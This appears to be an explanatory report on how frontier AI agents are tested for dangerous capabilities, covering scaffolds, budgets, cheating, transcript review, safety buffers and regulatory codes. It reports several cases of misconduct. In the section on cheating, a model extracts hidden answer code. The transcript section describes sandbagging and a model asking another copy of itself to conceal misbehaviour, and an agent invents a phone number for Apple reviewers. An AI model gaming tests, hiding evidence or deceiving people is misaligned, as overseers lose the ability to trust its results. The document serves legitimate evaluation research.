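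Both companies found the new abilities before a general release, and both limited access. But AISI's forecasts were too low, even though it had been raising them all year, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to build, about the same as the time between the releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

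## How tool-using models are tested for dangerous capabilities

Forecasts like AISI's can be wrong, so developers and governments also test each new model directly. Most tests of agents still follow the pattern of a 2023 study by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each of them twelve tasks to find out how close such agents were to surviving without human help. To do this, an agent would have to earn money, buy computing power, copy itself to new machines and try something else when a plan failed.

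| Choice | What the 2023 team decided |
|---|---|
| Threat | An agent that supports and copies itself |
| Tasks | Twelve, from finding a password in a set of files to retraining a small model |
| Environment | A virtual machine, with people checking actions that would affect the outside world |
| Tools and scaffold | Commands, code and, for three of the agents, a web browser and the option of delegating work |
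| Attempts | One per agent and task |
| Scoring | A person judged each run complete, partly complete or not complete |

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues did not conclude that the underlying models were safe, because better scaffolds, custom tools or fine-tuning could turn the same models into more capable agents. They also warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless someone tested those models partway through training.

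### The threat and the tasks

Testers start with a threat model, a description of the harm they fear and how it could happen. CSIS recommends specifying the harmful outcome, who would cause it, what that person or group already has, and which obstacle the model would remove. These details determine what to test. A criminal group may already employ good programmers but lack the ability to find new software flaws, in which case testers can concentrate on that ability. If the concern is one person with no training, testers need to know whether a novice could complete the whole process with the model's help.

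Testers can rarely let an agent carry out the harmful act, so they use substitute tasks. The 2023 team chose tasks that it was fairly confident a self-sufficient agent could do, so an agent that fails most of them is probably not self-sufficient. Passing them is much weaker evidence of self-sufficiency, since an agent that can set up a server may still be far from able to pay for one. A failure also reveals little about an agent's ability if its cause is trivial. In one run, a person had to scroll a web page by hand because the browsing tool was faulty.

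The team chose twelve tasks with different kinds of obstacles. If all of them had depended on the same skill, the scores would have stayed near zero until a model acquired it and then risen together, another sudden jump created by the test's design.

### Refusals and containment

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which can hide what the models can do. In the 2023 study, one task was to obtain a student's login details by email, with the student's consent. The agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and the testers overrode each refusal because they were measuring ability, not willingness. They also planned to redirect any emails to themselves and respond as the student, but the agent mistakenly researched a different person with the same name.

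Outside testers usually need the developer's help to get past refusals like those that limited RAND's biology assessment. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

In 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside their test environments, so containment is now part of test design. Containment limits how realistic a test can be. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and should not try to. An agent with no internet connection also cannot look up a manual or download a program, so its score may understate what it could do outside the test. Testers can partly compensate by copying manuals and programs into the test environment beforehand.

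### How much the scaffold changes the score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. In the first scaffold, the model alternates between planning and acting. In the second, the same model plans, acts and reviews progress in three separate roles. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

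On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the first scaffold and 84% with the second. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 28 points to 14.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the elicitation gap was 25 points for the weakest model and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the strongest model had the largest. We therefore can't assume that the gap will close by itself as models improve.

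The tools may explain much of the 28-point gap. The first scaffold had a full web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it had no text editor. There was no clear difference between Opus's scores with the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools. The division of labour made a clearer difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model. It answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly with the plan-first scaffold, well below its score with the three-role one. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to control costs, so the gaps may be a different size when people use the models normally.

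The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles show an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's context methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
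| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second scaffold preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. Astra did better with the second scaffold at the lowest effort than with the standard one at the highest, and the runs cost less. The gain came from better memory and did not require a code interpreter. ARC Prize tested code execution separately in a third scaffold, where Astra wrote its own programs for each game.

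OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells access to these features, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

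Comparing scores from different scaffolds can make progress look faster than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. With the standard scaffold for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of scaffold.

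ARC Prize will keep publishing both kinds of score because they serve different purposes. A common, simple scaffold allows a fairer comparison between models. A test for danger should use the better scaffold if the people in the threat model could obtain it, since they would have no reason to use a weaker one.

### What a comparison with and without tools isolates

Testers measure what tools contribute by running the same model on the same tasks with and without them. The prompts, time limit, token budget and number of attempts have to stay the same, or the difference in scores will include the effect of changing them. This happened in *The Endless Exam*, where the models with tools also had no token limit. A model that normally has tools may also do unusually badly without them, as Cheng and colleagues found with their small model.

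A comparison of this kind doesn't measure how much the model helps a person, who might be able to use the same tools without the model. To separate the model's effect from that of the tools, testers need four groups. Suppose 400 volunteers, in groups of 100, try to produce a correct list of overdue books from a messy spreadsheet. The invented numbers below are how many succeed in each group.

| | Without a model | With a model |
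|---|---|---|
| Without a code interpreter | 20 | 40 |
| With a code interpreter | 50 | 80 |

The model adds 30 successes among people who already have an interpreter and 20 among people without one, so the model and interpreter together add 10 more successes than the sum of their separate effects. This extra gain should be large if tools turn a harmless skill into a dangerous one. A tester who compared only the first and last groups would find 60 more successes in the last group and might wrongly credit them all to the model. Few studies include all four groups, partly because recruiting people is slow and expensive. The novice trial in biology had two groups, both with internet access.

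### Budgets and repeated attempts

Too small a token budget or too little preparation can hide an ability, just as a poor scaffold can. Starace notes that METR's staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons and did less for the others. METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

Testers also have to decide how many failures are enough. If all of $n$ independent attempts fail, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

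$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent fails all $n$ independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate, assuming that rate is constant, is about 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100. At that rate, an attacker who made another $n$ attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated failure in testing therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would succeed in the same number of attempts. The 2023 study allowed one attempt at each task, so a failure gave very little information about how often the agent would succeed.

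An agent that fails a task usually fails it again, so real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, and further attempts help an attacker less than it suggests. After several failures, testers may do better to change the prompt or the scaffold than to run the same agent a hundred more times.

### What published studies leave out

Many academic studies of language models test weak models and give few details of how they tested them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the best model in each paper lay behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. The gap was widening by about 4 points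 a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers did not say when the tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report such details may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the whole collection could lie between 3.52 points and the estimate that relies on assumed dates.

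The researchers could obtain the full text of only about a quarter of the papers. Among those that tested a model capable of using tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Among those that tested a reasoning model, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. 1.18% reported every setting that applied to their model. A language model extracted this information from the papers, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

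Missing details matter most when a paper reports that a model failed. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reader who learns that AI can't do a task may not realise that the researchers tested an old model with no tools. But a newer model might also have failed, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not test this by rerunning any of the studies they audited.

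Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine separate settings each reduce a score to 90% of what it would have been, which leaves 39% of the original score. In practice the settings interact. For example, a longer token budget may make up for a poor prompt.

### When a model cheats

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. An agent may find the answers or exploit a fault in the scoring program, and the automatic scorer then records a success. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

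| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success is worse for most purposes, because an agent that copies the answer to a two-week programming job hasn't shown that it can do two weeks of programming. When METR left those runs out, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's time horizon.

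METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

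Ideally, testers fix the fault and run the task again, though this takes time and a capable model may find another fault. Clearer instructions could also help, since METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. In any case, testers should record the cheating, because if the threat model concerns attacks on software, an agent that broke into the scoring program has shown a relevant ability even though it failed the task.

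### Reading what the agent did

Testers can seldom tell from a score alone whether an agent cheated, misunderstood the task or ran into a broken tool. To find out, they read the transcript, which records the agent's messages, actions and results. Long runs can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, so testers often use another model to search for suspicious passages. Either the model or the human reader may miss some.

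Transcripts can also contain signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that testers would also have noticed more serious deception. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. A clean transcript is therefore only limited evidence of good behaviour, and METR says that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its faults.

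Some researchers run very few tests and spend most of their effort reading transcripts. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and closely studying what it does. People may step in when an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, is unrelated to the ability being tested.

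The argument for such tests is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. If a task is specified precisely enough to score automatically, developers can also train a model on similar tasks, so a high score may not carry over to real work. Benchmark questions also leak into training data. Scores can be too low because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks has to keep each one inexpensive, and an agent may fail because of a small technical obstacle that a person could remove in a minute.

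In their first test, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on development, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

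The transcript also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A test that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed this. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because agents might soon be able to submit large numbers of apps.

A single successful test proves that an agent can do a task, which is useful as an early warning, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. A single failure shows even less. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are hard to reproduce and can't rank models reliably. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved alone, so they recommend recording every intervention and publishing the transcripts.

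Open-world tests are harder to use for dangerous abilities because testers have to keep the agent away from the real world. They can let an agent publish an app, for example, but not attack a real company without permission. Instead, they can use harmless projects that need similar planning and persistence, or isolated copies of real systems. AISI's Zero Energy range is close to the second approach.

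### How large a safety buffer should be

Testers compare each result with a threshold. Under Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer, protective measures begin at a capability level below the one judged dangerous. The size of the buffer depends on how much an agent's capability could grow before the next test.

Suppose a time horizon of $T$ would be dangerous, horizons double every $d$ months, and tests take place every $m$ months. Suppose also that better scaffolds could multiply the horizon by a further factor $g$ between tests. Protective measures should then begin at a horizon of

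$$A=\frac{T}{g\times 2^{m/d}}.$$

If horizons double every four months and models are tested every six months, capability grows by a factor of $2^{6/4}$, or about 2.8, between tests. If better scaffolds add a factor of 1.5, the total is about 4.2. Protective measures therefore have to begin at just under a quarter of the dangerous level, or about 9.4 hours if that level is 40 hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is well below 40 hours but would already trigger the measures.

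The result depends a good deal on the inputs. In the third row below, protective measures take two months to put in place, so capability can grow for eight months.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Delay before measures work | Start at this share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | none | 24% |
| 4 months | 3 months | none | 40% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 17% |
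| 3 months | 6 months | none | 17% |
| 8 months | 6 months | none | 40% |

These figures assume that capability grows steadily and that the time horizon is a good measure of the danger. Both assumptions may be false for a particular ability, especially one that depends on a single missing piece of knowledge. The factor of 1.5 is only illustrative, and applying it may double-count some progress, because part of the measured trend in horizons came from better scaffolds. The calculation also assumes that the test is accurate. METR's lowest estimate for Sol had an interval reaching 40 hours, so comparing the top of the interval with the trigger would be safer.

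A large buffer can also lead a developer to restrict useful work too early. If horizons double every four months and scaffolds don't improve, a model line that has just reached a quarter of the dangerous level will take about eight months to reach that level, and restrictions during that time may have no benefit. Developers can use a smaller buffer if they test more often.

Developers can also test whenever something important changes. If they test every new model before anyone uses it, the buffer only has to cover better scaffolds and light fine-tuning, not the improvement from one model to the next. This works less well when a company uses unfinished models internally before testing them.

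Testers can also state in advance how much further development a judgement covers. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose serious risks from automated AI research or from agents that copied themselves. METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged that its earlier conclusion covered the model. Such a judgement is useful only if testers can recognise when a new model is more than an incremental step.

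### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety covers all three of the main problems with testing:

- **Elicitation:** signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, at least matching what likely attackers could realistically do and the tools and scaffolds that users are expected to have.
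- **Margins:** when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for improvements after the test and for the chance that the test missed something.
- **Retesting:** they must define points that trigger lighter tests and, for their most capable models, update their safety report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code also requires outside evaluators in most cases. It does not specify the size of the margin, so a company could satisfy the wording with 10% or 75% if it could justify the choice. If horizons double every four months, a company that tested only when its six-monthly report was due would need a margin about as large as the one in the worked example.

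Companies' own frameworks are generally less specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

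The researchers say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly. Even the combined best practice scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the assessment that covers thresholds. Many frameworks define unacceptable risk with words such as "severe" rather than a measurable condition. Companies also often write that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept their commitments.

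These scores cover the frameworks that companies had published by 2025, and they measure what the companies promised in writing, not what they do. A company may test more thoroughly than its framework promises. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a second version of the model and advice on setting up the scaffold. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. Under a California law that Stelling and colleagues describe, large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them. The law makes a promise to retest easier to enforce but also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.
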